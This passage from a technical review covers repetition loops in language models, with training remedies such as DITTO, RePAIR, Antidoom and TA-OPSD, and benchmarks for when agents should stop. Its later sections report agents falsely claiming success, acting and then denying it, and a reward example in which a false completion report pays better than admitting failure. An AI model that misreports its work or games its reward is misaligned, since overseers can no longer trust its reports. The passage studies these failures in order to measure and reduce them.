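Their own method, DITTO, trains on artificial loops. It takes a sentence from the training text, repeats it until it fills the model's input of 1,536 tokens, and applies this loss to each token in the n-th copy:

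loss = −log(1 − |pₙ − λ × pₙ₋₁|)

Here pₙ is the token's probability in that copy and pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous one. With λ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the probability halves with each copy, for example from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. The loss rises if the probability falls further, so DITTO does not push the model to rule out repetition altogether. Half of the updates use ordinary text, where names and set phrases have to recur.

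DITTO reduced the share of repeated sentences in greedy output from 14.5% to 2.85% and improved perplexity from 25.68 to 24.33. Unlikelihood training with both penalties reduced the share to 0.05%, but human raters preferred DITTO's text in 65% of comparisons.

*Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) later combined the unlikelihood loss with reinforcement learning. Guan and Huang had found that models learn to repeat first, so they kept a copy of the model from early in training and added its scores to the main model's wherever the copy wrongly predicted a repetition. The main model then had to learn only what the copy lacked. With greedy decoding, this reduced the share of tokens that had appeared in the previous 128 from 83.3% to 62.5%, though some loops remained. The share was 76.9% with unlikelihood training and 46.3% in human text.

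The early methods have not held up well on newer models. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested them on pruned Llama models. Pruning removes part of a network so that it takes less computation to run, but it also makes loops more common. They retrained each pruned model to match the original's probabilities and added one method at a time. They counted an output as a loop if one repeated phrase of 4 to 16 tokens made up more than 30% of it.

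| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only | 7.3% | 1.13% | 1.97% |
| + unlikelihood training | 5.37% | 1.50% | 3.10% |
| + ScaleGrad | 7.8% | 1.20% | 2.23% |
| + DITTO | 5.27% | 1.30% | 1.30% |
| + RePAIR | 2.23% | 0.50% | 0.63% |

Unlikelihood training reduced loops in only one of the three models, DITTO in two, and ScaleGrad in none. Several of the differences were only a few texts in a thousand. Lee and colleagues argue that such methods train the model to avoid certain tokens but not which tokens to write instead. The 2026 survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* similarly concludes that a penalty term alone does not correct the skewed probabilities that ordinary training produces.

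### The first tokens of a loop

RePAIR, the most effective addition in the table, targets the point where repetition begins. Lee and colleagues first tested how much that point matters by generating 1,000 texts with an unpruned model, replacing the first two tokens of each loop with likely alternatives and letting the model continue. With greedy decoding, the loop rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. With sampling, it fell from 5.9% to 0.7%, but some of that drop might have occurred anyway, since a second random draw can avoid a loop without any replacement. The greedy result is stronger evidence because greedy decoding would have reproduced the same loop without the replacement.

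A small drop in the per-token probability of staying in a loop also makes long loops much less likely. If that probability is ρ, the model stays in the loop for n tokens with probability ρⁿ. For 100 tokens, that is 37% at ρ = 0.99 and 0.6% at ρ = 0.95.

For each loop, RePAIR takes the text up to the first repetition and pairs two continuations: the pruned model's loop and a normal continuation from the unpruned model. If ℓ⁺ is the average loss per token on the normal continuation and ℓ⁻ the average loss on the loop, training minimises

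max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

This loss term is zero once the model favours the normal continuation by the margin m. Training on about 4,000 pairs worked nearly as well as training on the full 12,000.

### How Antidoom works

In July 2026, Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* took this idea further with Antidoom, which trains on a single token per loop. Liquid AI develops small models that can run on phones and laptops. The method has five steps:

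1. The model answers hard maths and coding prompts at a low temperature, which makes loops more likely.
2. A detector looks for a passage that occurs at least four times in a row and covers at least 60 characters.
3. The software finds the first token of the first repeat. In "Let me check. Let me check. Let me check.", that is the second "Let".
4. It collects up to 20 other tokens that the model considered likely at that position, leaving out fragments and punctuation.
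5. Training raises these alternatives above the repeated token at that one position.

The second "Let" is a sensible target because the first may be a good step, and by the fourth the repeated phrase may be too probable to prevent.

In an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common tokens at this position were " the" (11.4%), " So" (4.5%), "Alternatively" (3.2%), "Wait" (2.6%) and " But" (2.5%). Together these five account for only about a quarter of the roughly 20,000 cases, so banning a short list of words would miss most loops. Liquid AI limits how often such tokens appear in the training set, because a model that can no longer write "Wait" reasons worse.

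Ordinary preference training, in its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares whole answers. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer r, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

where p₀ is the model before training, β sets the strength and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If a rejected answer has 500 good tokens and then loops, DPO lowers the probability of the good tokens too, unless the preferred answer shares them.

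Antidoom's loss uses only the scores (logits) at one position. It compares each alternative token's score with the repeated token's, and a comparison stops contributing to the loss once the alternative leads by a set margin. Two further terms keep the scores near their original values, loosely for the repeated token and its alternatives and tightly for the rest of the vocabulary. Using many alternatives avoids replacing one overused word with another.

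Preference training on whole answers can also reduce loops. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) used looping transcriptions of scanned pages as the rejected answers in DPO. This reduced the loop rate by up to 87.6%, and their two final models looped on 0.40% and 0.20% of pages. Lee and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by training the same pruned model with DPO and with RePAIR. The share of repeated 6-grams was 6.56% with neither method, 3.45% with DPO and 3.01% with RePAIR, so most of the reduction did not depend on targeting the start of the loop.

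### Antidoom's results, and a test by someone else

Liquid AI reports that the share of answers that looped on its test prompts fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in the early version of LFM2.5-2.6B. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another developer, the share fell from 22.9% to 1% with greedy decoding. Benchmark scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the reduction in looping because the training data contain no new facts about maths or code. The company developed the method, chose the prompts and made all the measurements itself.

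Before training, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better as the temperature rose, because it looped less. After training, it scored best at low temperatures and got worse near 1. Some of the advice to run reasoning models at a higher temperature may therefore reflect only the need to avoid loops.

Liquid AI stops training when the alternatives outrank the repeated token in 35% of the training cases, and found that training further often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops elsewhere, so the company sometimes repeats the whole procedure.

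An outside test found a smaller effect. In August 2026, jiguack, in *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora*, applied the same method to the larger Qwen3.5-9B and measured it on 153 maths problems that had supplied no training data:

| Output cap | Version | Loops | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | untrained | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| 8,000 tokens | untrained, repetition penalty of 1.10 | 12.4% | 63.4% |
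| 8,000 tokens | trained (three variants) | 19.6–26.8% | 67–68% |
| 8,000 tokens | trained, with penalty | 7.2% | 69.9% |
| 32,000 tokens | untrained | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| 32,000 tokens | trained | 34.0% | 86.9% |
| 32,000 tokens | trained, with penalty | 16.3% | 85.0% |

This shows that training doesn't always remove nearly all loops. It doesn't refute Liquid AI's figures, because the model, the prompts and the number of training cases (5,361) were all different, and two runs with identical settings differed by six points in accuracy. A simple repetition penalty suppressed more loops than the training did, but the training turned more of them into correct answers. At the lower cap, one trained variant fixed 26 answers and broke 5, while the penalty fixed 21 and broke 10.

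Measuring accuracy alone would have hidden part of the problem. In 18 of the 153 untrained runs with the higher cap, the model found the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until the cap. One run went through the same 228-word cycle 71 times. The scoring code also marked one run that never finished as correct, because the code reduced the correct answer, "east", to an empty string, which matched the run's empty answer.

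Many of these runs lacked only a final statement. On 49 contest problems, jiguack had the software end the untrained model's reasoning at the budget limit and write the opening words of an answer. Correct answers rose from 27 to 35, and no correct answer became wrong.

### How reinforcement learning adds or removes runaway output

Reinforcement learning lets a model write answers and then makes tokens from rewarded answers more likely. In the widely used GRPO method, the model writes several answers to one problem, and each answer's advantage measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The original version divides this advantage by the length of the answer, so every token receives

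push per token = advantage / number of tokens

For two wrong answers with an advantage of −1, this gives

- 1,000 tokens: −1/1,000 = −0.001 per token
- 10,000 tokens: −1/10,000 = −0.0001 per token

Each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty. If the model made the same mistake at token 500 in both answers, training corrects it a tenth as strongly in the longer one. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, so the bias towards length mainly affects problems the model gets wrong, which are also the ones on which reasoning models tend to loop. A 2025 correction called Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. With a constant of 1,000, every token in both answers receives −0.001, and the longer answer receives ten times the total penalty.

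Even then, this kind of training does little to break an established loop. It changes a token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a loop token at 0.999 changes only 1/500 as much as a token at 0.5. Unlikelihood training changes the score in proportion to p, so its effect is strongest where the model is most certain to repeat itself.

A reward for correct answers also gives no signal when every answer in the group fails. If all of them loop, each one equals the average and has an advantage of zero. Developers therefore add terms for length or repetition. DAPO, a training system that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, leaves answers of up to 16,384 tokens alone and then applies

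penalty = (16,384 − length) / 4,096

until it reaches −1 at the cap of 20,480 tokens. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The rule treats a long correct proof and a loop of the same length alike, and a loop that ends after 2,000 tokens costs nothing.

Another option is to leave answers that hit the cap out of the training signal. This protects long but sound reasoning from a penalty it doesn't deserve, but it also lets loops go unpunished, so it needs a separate penalty for repetition. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* (January 2026) describes a model trained with both, and gives the loop rate after each stage:

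| Stage | Loops |
|---|---|
| Midtraining (further pretraining that includes reasoning) | 15.74% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 14.98% |
| Preference training | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.36% |

In the preference stage, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, and any answer that looped became the rejected one, regardless of its quality. Early in reinforcement learning, a penalty on repeated n-grams further discouraged loops. Looping fell from 4.32% to 0.36% in this last stage, again by the developer's own figures. The penalty can't be given all the credit, because the stage also included rewards for correct answers and the merging of many separately trained versions. Fine-tuning on good examples did almost nothing to reduce looping. Those examples contain no loops, so they don't show the model how to leave one.

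Looping answers also waste time during training. The developers of MiniMax-M1, an open reasoning model from 2025, cut off an answer once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 0.99. Because this rule uses token probabilities instead of the text, it can catch a numbered list whose numbers keep changing. But it would miss semantic loops with varied wording, where the next token stays uncertain.

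### Training the decision to stop

He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, trained models to avoid both errors at once. They started from self-distillation, in which a fixed copy of the model is given the reference solution and acts as the teacher. The student writes its own answer and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at every token.

With this method, Qwen3-1.7B made both errors. On one contest problem about a lottery, it gave a wrong answer after 13 tokens in one attempt and the right one after 2,251 in another. To see how often stopping early caused the error, He and colleagues examined 93 wrong answers by the original model that were shorter than the teacher's correct ones. When they removed the end token and let the teacher continue, 34 of the 93 became correct. But the teacher had seen the solution, so the student might have corrected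 fewer by itself.

The new method, TA-OPSD, adds a loss for the choice between stopping and continuing. If q is the teacher's probability of stopping at a given point and p the student's, the loss is

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This loss is zero when the student and teacher give the same probability of stopping. If the student's probability is 0.6 and the teacher's is 0.05, the loss is 0.70. The loss compares only two outcomes, stopping and continuing, whereas in the ordinary loss the end token is one entry among many thousands.

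TA-OPSD also brings back the unlikelihood loss in a narrower form. It applies the loss only to loops that the model itself has written, starting at the third occurrence of a phrase and keeping the original text before it. The same words remain acceptable elsewhere. The table shows the effect of each part on three maths contests:

| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Correct | Reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
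| Self-distillation | 22.99% | 7.55% |
| + stop/continue loss | 26.34% | 6.46% |
| + unlikelihood loss on loops | 23.66% | 2.92% |
| + both | 27.82% | 4.77% |

Removing loops alone improved accuracy only a little, and most of the gain came from teaching the model to continue. On one contest, short wrong answers to problems the teacher could solve fell from 46 to 11 of 360. But the two aims also conflict, since adding the stop/continue loss to the unlikelihood loss raised the share of capped answers from 2.92% to 4.77%. The average length hardly changed (5,219 and 5,198 tokens) because longer answers in some cases offset shorter ones in others, so the average alone would not have shown the improvement.

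The benefit was smaller in larger models, falling from 4.84 points in the smallest to 1.32 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Training can also address some semantic loops. When a language model picked the negative examples by meaning rather than with a text-matching rule, accuracy stayed the same and capped answers fell further, to 3.26%.

### Finishing, asking and giving up

An agent has more choices than a model writing a single answer. It can keep working, ask the user, admit failure or report success, and the reward decides which of these it learns. Suppose success earns 1 and the agent has a 30% chance of succeeding within 20 more steps. A question to the user costs 0.10 and raises that chance to 80%. The program that checks the work wrongly accepts 5% of false reports. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best choice depends on the cost of a step:

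| Choice | Steps are free | 0.01 per step | 0.02 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Ask, then work | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Admit failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falsely report success | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If training doesn't penalize steps, continuing to work always has a higher expected reward than admitting failure, as long as there is any chance of success. The agent therefore has no incentive to stop before the step cap. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, continuing would still be the better choice on this task, but the agent would stop on tasks with a lower chance of success.

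With a penalty of 0.02 per step, continuing to work is no longer worthwhile. Asking the user would be best, but many training environments have no user who can answer, so the agent cannot learn to ask there. Of the remaining choices, a false report earns slightly more reward than an honest admission of failure. Pressure for brevity can therefore produce both premature stopping and false claims of completion. Subtracting 0.5 for each false report that the checker catches would lower the expected reward for a false report to 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.425, making an honest admission the better choice. A better checker also helps, but a larger step penalty makes the problem worse.

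A context limit can have a similar effect. In 2025, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context was nearly full, even if plenty of room was left. Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations early, which is a milder form of premature stopping, but the cause is unknown.

Training against loops could in principle cause the same error. In jiguack's tests, longer Antidoom training kept shortening the answers, while accuracy on 30 problems rose from 80.0% to 86.7% and then fell to 83.3%. The fall amounts to one problem, which is too little to show that the extra training hurt accuracy, but it is a reason to keep checking.

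The stop/continue loss could be applied to agents by treating "finish" as the stopping action and giving the teacher access to the hidden tests. He and colleagues tried it only on maths, where an answer is either right or wrong and the model has nobody to ask. An agent would also need training cases in which the right decision is to ask or to give up, because otherwise it would learn from the teacher only when to continue and when to declare success.

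### Symptom or cause?

Whether a method removes the cause of a loop depends on what started it. If developers left the end token out of the loss by mistake, restoring it removes the cause. A repetition penalty would not fix this mistake, because the extra text often doesn't repeat what came before.

If a model loops because it can't work out the next step, Antidoom can make it try something else, as a sampling rule can, but doesn't teach it how to solve the problem. Rewarding correct answers can teach it this, provided that some attempts succeed. Length and n-gram penalties only make the failed attempts shorter or less repetitive.

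Methods that weaken copying itself address a more basic cause, since self-reinforcement sustains verbatim loops regardless of what started them. DITTO weakens the copying of whole sentences, while repetition dropout weakens copying during pretraining but makes the model somewhat worse at predicting text. That tradeoff may be avoidable. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, models trained with HAPAX copied 66% less text verbatim, yet did better than ordinary models on 13 of 21 tasks that require learning from examples in the prompt.

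To test whether a method weakens loops or only makes them less likely to start, researchers can feed the trained model a sentence repeated ten times and measure how likely it is to continue repeating it. Lee and colleagues did this with FOCUS, a companion to RePAIR that concentrates retraining on tokens the unpruned model is confident about. The probability of continuing the loop rose more slowly than after ordinary retraining, and adding RePAIR lowered it further. Liquid AI's results for Antidoom show that the model enters fewer loops, but they don't include this measurement, so they don't show whether it can leave a loop more easily.

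## How should stopping be tested in autonomous agents?

In jiguack's maths tests, accuracy did not reveal all of the looping, and success rates can miss even more of it in agents. When a run reaches its step cap, a benchmark usually records a failure, just as it would for a wrong answer after ten steps. When an agent finishes its task and then keeps working for hours, the run counts as a success as long as the result is still intact at the end.

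### How benchmarks record runs that reach a limit

*scBench* (2026), which tests agents on the analysis of gene activity in single cells, allows 100 steps. An agent that uses them all without writing an answer file scores zero. If the time limit ends the run instead, the harness grades whatever the file contains, so an agent that writes the right answer and then loops until time runs out still gets full marks.

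Some studies record more than whether the agent succeeded. *When Agents Fail* (2026) counts a correct software repair as a success even if the run later ends abnormally, but has a separate category of "clean runs" that must also end normally. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) separates unsuccessful runs that hit the time limit, hit the step limit or submitted wrong work, and also compares the length of successful runs. On the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench that a Qwen model solved both with and without compression of the agent's history, one compression method raised the number of model calls by about 180%, which a success rate would not show.

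In *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, 1,354 of 1,602 runs ended normally and 224 filled the model's context window. Of the runs that ended normally, 47.4% met the standard for success, and none of the others did. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 both had windows of about a million tokens, but Gemini never reached a limit and Muse Spark was cut off in 52.8% of its runs. Whether an agent reaches the limit therefore depends on how it works as well as on the size of the limit. Leaving out the runs that reach it would overstate the performance of the weakest models.

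Raising an agent's step cap may add few successes. The main agent in *CURA* (2026) solved 77.0% of 361 computer tasks within 50 steps, and another 50 steps added only 3.3 percentage points. Only 6 of its 70 scored failures reached the cap, and it made 64 false claims of completion. A smaller agent's failures were concentrated at the cap. A success rate doesn't show whether an agent needs a better check of its work, like the first, or a way to stop, like the second.

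### The correct outcome in five kinds of case

A test of stopping needs a correct outcome for every task, including those that an agent can't or shouldn't complete.

| Case | Correct outcome | Too early | Too late | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Check the result, change nothing more and stop | Stops while a part is still missing | Keeps editing, or undoes the result | Reports a repair that it did not make |
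| Impossible | Explain what prevents completion and stop | Gives up although another permitted method would work | Keeps trying after seeing clear evidence | Reports success or invents a result |
| Blocked, needs a person | Ask a specific question and hold back risky actions | Asks about something it could look up | Guesses, or repeats the blocked step | Claims an approval that nobody gave |
| Open-ended, with a budget | Deliver the best result once more work isn't worth its cost | Stops while cheap, clear gains remain | Exceeds the budget, or spends it on changes nobody values | Describes work that it did not do |
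| Open-ended, no budget | Complete one usable piece, report it and return control | Stops before producing anything usable | Continues without adding anything the user wants | Describes progress that did not happen |

Developers' published rules support parts of this table. Under the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a model that can't fulfil an instruction should say so explicitly. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault, so an agent can also stop too early by asking for help.

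An ordinary success score can count a correct stop as a failure. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a web agent called Fara had to book a flat. It found the right one but stopped at the payment page, because its developers had trained it not to enter payment details. The run failed under the standard score, so the study adds a "Safe Pass" for such cases. An agent that stops too late can also undo a finished task. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes a phone agent that was supposed to turn on Bluetooth but kept pressing the switch, turning it on and off.

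For the first three cases, testers can design each task to have a known correct outcome. *HERA* (2026) pairs a feasible version of each request with an infeasible one. Its reviewers run a reference solution on the feasible version. For the infeasible version, they identify the obstacle and check that no permitted alternative gets around it, because a model's failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible.

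### Who judges open-ended work?

An open-ended task contains no answer that a program could check, so someone has to decide how much further work is worth. If there is a budget, this should be the person who pays for the run, and they should decide before seeing the results. Let Uₜ be the value of the result after round t, minus the cost so far. If the agent stops after round s, it loses

loss = (highest Uₜ in any round) − Uₛ

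Suppose the values after each of four rounds are 3, 5, 4 and 3.5. Compared with stopping after the second round, stopping after the first loses 2 and stopping after the fourth loses 1.5. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves that this loss is the sum of the losses from each wrong decision. An agent that stops after the fourth round loses 1 by continuing after the second and another 0.5 by continuing after the third.

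A program can sometimes measure the value of another round. In *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025), a model tries to make code run faster, so testers can time the code to see whether another round helped. The model often stopped too early, either after one large improvement or after several failed attempts. For an essay or a research report, testers would have to save versions from different points in the run and ask independent readers which they prefer, without revealing the order or the cost. Whoever pays for the run can then weigh those preferences against the cost.

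When a run has no budget, only the user who gave the instruction or the operator who deployed the agent can say how long it should continue. Testers could show the run in order to a sample of users and operators and ask where they would have stopped it. The answers will vary, so testers should report a range of acceptable stopping points. Another copy of the same model would be a poor judge because it may share the agent's habits. Returning control after one complete piece of work is a sensible default, since the user can ask for more.

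### Tests of finished, impossible and blocked tasks

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave coding agents 200 bug reports for bugs that someone had already fixed. The correct response was to leave the program alone, though agents could change tests and documentation. Five models made needless changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers also tried different instructions, and tested two models on 150 tasks where an earlier repair was wrong or incomplete:

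| Instruction | Bug fixed, agent correctly leaves code alone (Sonnet 4.6 / GPT-5.4 mini) | Bug not fully fixed, agent wrongly leaves code alone (same models) |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% / 60.5% | 70.7% / 77.3% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% / 36.5% | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% / 47.5% | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% / 88.5% | 81.3% / 93.6% |

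Explicit permission to change nothing helped, but an instruction to reproduce the bug did not help without that permission. The permission also made both models more likely to overlook a bug that was still there. A test with only finished tasks would not have revealed this drawback.

To create impossible tasks, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed the tools that three models had all needed to solve the original tasks. Human checkers reviewed 283 of the 1,036 resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. The agents had to judge feasibility before they started. They wrongly continued in 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of cases, and these runs used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped early. Giving the planning to a separate model cut the rate to as little as 2.6%, but that is only an improvement if the agents still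 attempt feasible tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also report that models often answered these impossible tasks correctly, apparently from memory. However, their counts of such answers equal the total number of runs in which a model wrongly continued, so it is unclear how many answers were correct.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests both errors together with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a conflict between two records, that makes it wrong to complete the second. An agent gets credit only if it completes the first and declines or asks a question on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should complete and 59.1% of those they should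 not.

On the tasks they should not have completed, agents went ahead in 19.7% of runs and stopped without explaining why in 17.8%. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed they had not. When the problem emerged only during the work, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output in 74% of the failures.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, test whether agents ask for help. Each of their 300 tasks has three to five gaps that only a person can fill, and the agent usually discovers them while working. A fixed language model plays the person and answers only relevant questions. If P is the share of questions that are relevant and R the share of gaps that the agent resolves, the score is

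Ask-F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has an R of 0.8 and a P of 0.08, so it scores 0.145. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on database tasks, 0.575. It solved 90.7% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask.

### Tests of false claims and early stopping

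*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the outcomes of 9,876 customer-service runs. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed runs for an airline and 47% for a shop, but only 3% for a telecoms company, where the simulated customer could check the result. The difference suggests that independent checks help prevent false claims of success, although the three settings differ in other ways.

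Language models were poor at detecting false claims of success. Advani measured detection as the chance that a judge gives a false success a higher suspicion score than a real one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. No language model judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on new tasks.

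Agents can wrongly report success even after checking their work. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether agents can get published research software running. Of 181 failed runs, the agent ended 102 itself, and in 60 of those it reported success. Many agents had run a real check, but it covered the wrong part or was weaker than the official one. None of the harnesses tested in *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) shows the agent the official criterion, so agents have to invent their own.

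One remedy is to separate the agent's claims from the decision to stop. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), the agent submits a certificate that links each final claim to something it observed, and a conventional program checks the links before the run can end. The paper's benchmark covers 48 tasks and eight kinds of faulty ending.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests newer models on writing code to control a robot. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15.0% of its failed attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the harness. In four successful attempts, Opus 5 failed to stop and reached a limit before reporting anything. A success rate doesn't distinguish these attempts from ones where the agent stopped on its own.

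Two studies measured both the savings from early stopping and its effect on performance. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness ended a run as soon as the model predicted that the run could not succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Luo and colleagues compared giving models a fixed number of experiments with letting them choose when to submit. When Qwen3-235B could choose, it made 25 tool calls instead of 99 in a letter-sequence puzzle, and its score fell by 6.44 points. With the same choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points in each of the other two settings.

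### How many runs are enough?

A test without any loops doesn't show that loops never happen. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An agent that completes 300 test runs without a loop could still loop in about 1% of runs. At that rate, a user who gives it 100 tasks would have a 63% chance of at least one loop (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a loop.

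Repeating the same tasks provides less evidence, because some prompts cause many loops and others none. If 300 runs consist of 30 tasks with ten attempts each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, they are worth about

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 55 independent runs

The upper limit is then about 5% instead of 1%.

### Runs that the cap cuts off

A run that the harness ends at step 100 counts as a failure to finish within 100 steps. Statisticians call its stopping time censored, because the run shows only that the agent would have stopped sometime after step 100.

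Suppose ten runs have a cap of 20 steps. Four end by themselves within 10 steps, and a server shutdown interrupts two others at step 10. Of the remaining four, two end by step 20 and the cap cuts off the other two. There are three ways to estimate the share of runs that would last beyond step 20:

- Leaving out the two interrupted runs gives 2/8 = 25%.
- Counting them as lasting beyond step 20 gives 4/10 = 40%.
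- The Kaplan–Meier method gives 6/10 × 2/4 = 30%.

The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the share of runs that passed step 10 by the share of runs still under observation that then passed step 20, so it uses interrupted runs for as long as they lasted. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that can end a run by making a claim, and treats runs without a claim by step 20 as censored.

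The method assumes that the interruption was unrelated to how the run was going. According to *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a step cap fixed in advance plausibly meets this condition, but stopping because the software can't read the agent's output does not. A token cap is a problem if the analysis counts steps, because it ends wordy runs after fewer steps, and these may be the runs that loop. Testers should therefore measure run length in the same unit as the cap. If a loop begins at step 40 and the cap later ends the run, they should still record a loop at step 40.

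### A proposed test protocol

The protocol proposed below combines methods from the work above and has not been tested. Its first part uses tasks for which testers already know whether the agent should stop. Each finished, impossible or blocked task is paired with a similar one that the agent should continue. Testers can vary the length of these tasks by adding necessary steps in the middle of a task or by joining several independent tasks, two methods that Wang and colleagues developed for HORIZON.

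The second part extends the earlier eight-condition experiment on self-reference to agents with tools. It tests every combination of these settings:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Openness of the prompt | defined task; open-ended with a token budget; open-ended without one |
| Subject | the tides; the agent's own earlier output |
| Step cap | 50; 500 |
| Temperature | 0; the developer's recommended setting |
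| Harness | keeps the full history; replaces older steps with a summary |

This makes 48 conditions. With 25 runs in each, there are 1,200 runs, and each factor with two settings divides them into two groups of 600. With the same error limits as before, that is enough to detect a rise in the loop rate from 2% to 5% if the runs are close to independent, so testers should use many versions of each prompt. Every agent needs the same tools, with the same descriptions, for finishing and for asking a person.

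The harness should save the state of the work after every step. For tasks with a known answer, testers can then run the official check on each saved state to find when the task was first completed. They should also repeat some of the runs that hit the cap, with a cap ten times higher, to see whether those agents would have stopped.

The results should include all of these measures for each condition:

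| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Loop rate | share of runs with a verbatim loop and, separately, with a semantic loop |
| Loop burden | share of all steps that lie inside a loop |
| Wasted tokens | share of tokens spent in loops, after the task was complete or after clear evidence that it was impossible |
| Recovery | share of loops after which the agent makes progress again |
| Premature stopping | share of runs that the agent ended although it could and should have continued |
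| False claims | share of final reports that contradict the saved state |

The measures of loop burden and recovery are adapted from *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which counts waiting steps in the total because repeated waiting can use up the budget. Testers should list necessary waiting separately.

No single measure is enough, because an agent can avoid loops and wasted tokens by quitting after its first step, or avoid premature stopping by never giving up, which wastes tokens. For the open-ended prompts, at least two people should judge each run for semantic loops and premature stopping without knowing which condition it came from, so that testers can report how often the judges disagree.
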